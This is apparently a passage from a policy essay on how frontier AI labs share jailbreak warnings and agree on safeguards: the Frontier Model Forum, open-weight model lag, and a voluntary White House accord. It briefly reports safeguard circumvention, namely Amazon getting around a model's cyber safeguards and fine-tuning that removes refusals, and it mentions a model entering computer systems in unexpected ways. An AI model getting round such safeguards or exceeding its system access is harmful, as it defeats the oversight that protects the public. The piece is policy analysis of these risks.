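One explanation is that safety is worth more to a lab than the invented figure of $10 million. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 for three weeks after Amazon found a way around its cyber safeguards, and a lab that expects such losses has a selfish reason to be strict. Some people at the labs surely also care about preventing an attack for its own sake. These motives are strongest when the danger is easy to see, such as when a model breaks into a real company. They may be weaker in biology, where nobody can show how close a model has come to causing harm.

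### The developers outside the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum appears to have announced no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. When it published version 1.0 of its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, five of its six members supplied supportive statements. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes no statement from Meta or from any developer outside the Forum. Meta's absence may mean nothing. Outsiders can comment on the scale until 21 December 2026.

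The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria may exclude the companies most in need of help. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. The safety requirement makes sense for a group that exchanges working jailbreaks, but a company with a poor safety record is more likely to have weaknesses that others already know how to fix.

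The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral and DeepSeek, all of which are outside the Forum. Mistral came last. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and these are overall grades rather than measurements of biological or cyber safeguards. FAR.AI's jailbreak test did measure safeguards, and SpaceXAI's Grok did worst on it.

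SpaceXAI is absent from the Forum but cooperates in other ways. In May 2026 it joined the US government's voluntary programme for testing models before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access May 2026* (2026). Its parent company, SpaceX, belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July to promote open models in cyber defence. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) reports at least 38 participants besides Nvidia, including IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face.

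Nvidia cites Hugging Face's experience as proof that defenders need open models. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them, but the example is real. The alliance could become another place to share warnings, but its purpose is to spread open models, and the Forum's members worry that people will misuse some of these models.

Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer is known to take part in the Forum's exchange. The American labs have instead used the Forum against Chinese companies they accuse of adversarial distillation.

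In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also announced a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. A channel between governments could help after an attack, but it would not by itself allow Anthropic to tell Moonshot about a jailbreak. Within days, Trump played down the agreement, telling reporters that he "didn't want to do anything" because the US was leading, the Associated Press reports.

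Makers of specialised biology models are absent because the Forum admits only developers of leading general-purpose models. A company or university with an excellent protein model does not qualify, even if it wants to cooperate. The Forum has published guidance on AI agents that use such tools, and Basecamp Research will contribute its biology models to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. Neither arrangement lets most of these developers receive the Forum's confidential warnings, even though one of their tools could be dangerous when combined with a member's agent.

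### What open-weight models leave for closed labs to protect

The safeguards that closed labs could agree on do not cover open-weight models. Even if a developer trains such a model to refuse dangerous requests, users can train it further until it stops refusing.

An agreement among closed labs therefore protects people mainly from abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

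If a closed lab releases a model with a new hacking ability in January, these figures suggest that anyone could download a model with a similar ability between about May and August. The lab's safeguards would still be useful until then. Maintainers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw, so defenders with early access could fix many of the most serious ones. A hospital that installs updates once a year would get much less protection.

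The gap could narrow or widen. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes the alarm in Washington in July, when Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 suggested that China might be catching up. But it also reports leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

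Chinese companies may also publish fewer of their best models. In November Baidu published the weights of a new model, but Alibaba offered its Qwen4-Max only as a service on its own computers. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers could add the same kinds of filters and checks as the American labs, though it might not.

#### Why the lag says nothing about biology

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers need to know when each kind first reached a given level of capability. In cyber, they can give both kinds the same automated tasks. In biology, they need to measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The largest trial of this kind tested only closed models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with an open-weight model, so researchers have no second date from which to calculate a lag.

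Researchers could compare scores on written virology questions instead, but in that trial such scores did not reliably predict how much the models helped novices.

The four-month gap for cyber may not apply to biology. The gap in biology could be longer if developers remove dangerous material from the training data for open-weight models. It could also be shorter, because some specialised biology models are already open-weight.

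A delay would also help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Four months is enough time to repair many programs, but usually far too little to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found, and Microsoft, a founding member of the Forum, signed the letter supporting them that Nvidia's chief executive circulated in July. The Forum's members therefore do not all have the same interest in restricting these models, and even the six would find it hard to agree on a joint standard against releasing them.

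### Agreements without penalties

There is no public record of any of the labs' joint efforts penalising a participant for poor safeguards. The Forum does not appear to require members to send warnings, and its guidance is voluntary. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, the dispute was about commercial terms.

The Forum is also poorly equipped to punish its members. Its board consists of one representative from each of the six members, so an accused company would help decide its own case. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which would not pay for much independent testing. It could expel a member, but that company would then stop receiving warnings, and its models would probably become less safe. Publishing each member's record on repairing weaknesses would pressure a careless company without cutting it off from those warnings.

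#### The White House accord

The widest recent agreement is the accord that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It includes one important developer from outside the Forum, xAI, but not Amazon or Microsoft. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' abilities during training and use, have an internal team verify these controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the findings.

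The accord is voluntary, and Trump's description of it as "morally binding" has no legal effect. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the finding goes to a committee of its own directors, who may choose to do nothing. The blog AI Central, which accuses the signatories of protecting their own position, points out that the 308-word text names no auditors, deadlines or consequences. The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

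Reports differ on what the signatories have since promised to do by 31 January 2027. The Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) gives that date as the deadline for the oversight committee to meet, not for minimum internal standards.

The companies are also due to publish a plan by the end of December for technical controls on their models in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to a White House statement quoted by Sputnik, the aim is to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". This would help prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but a company could meet that aim without improving its safeguards against biological misuse, because a model can help someone with a pathogen without entering any computer system.

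The accord could still gain some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A victim's lawyer might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. The accord's text also leaves open whether the steps could become law.

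So far the US government has done more than any joint body to hold back individual models. In June 2026, weeks after restricting Fable 5, the White House told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release. Altman told staff that officials would approve customers one by one during a preview period, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

A government can solve the problem in the two-lab example by imposing the same safeguard on both labs, so that neither gains by leaving it out. It is harder to impose safeguards on a model that people download from abroad. Hashim supports the government's intervention but notes that officials had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. A lab that wanted to avoid a delay therefore could not know how strict its safeguards had to be.
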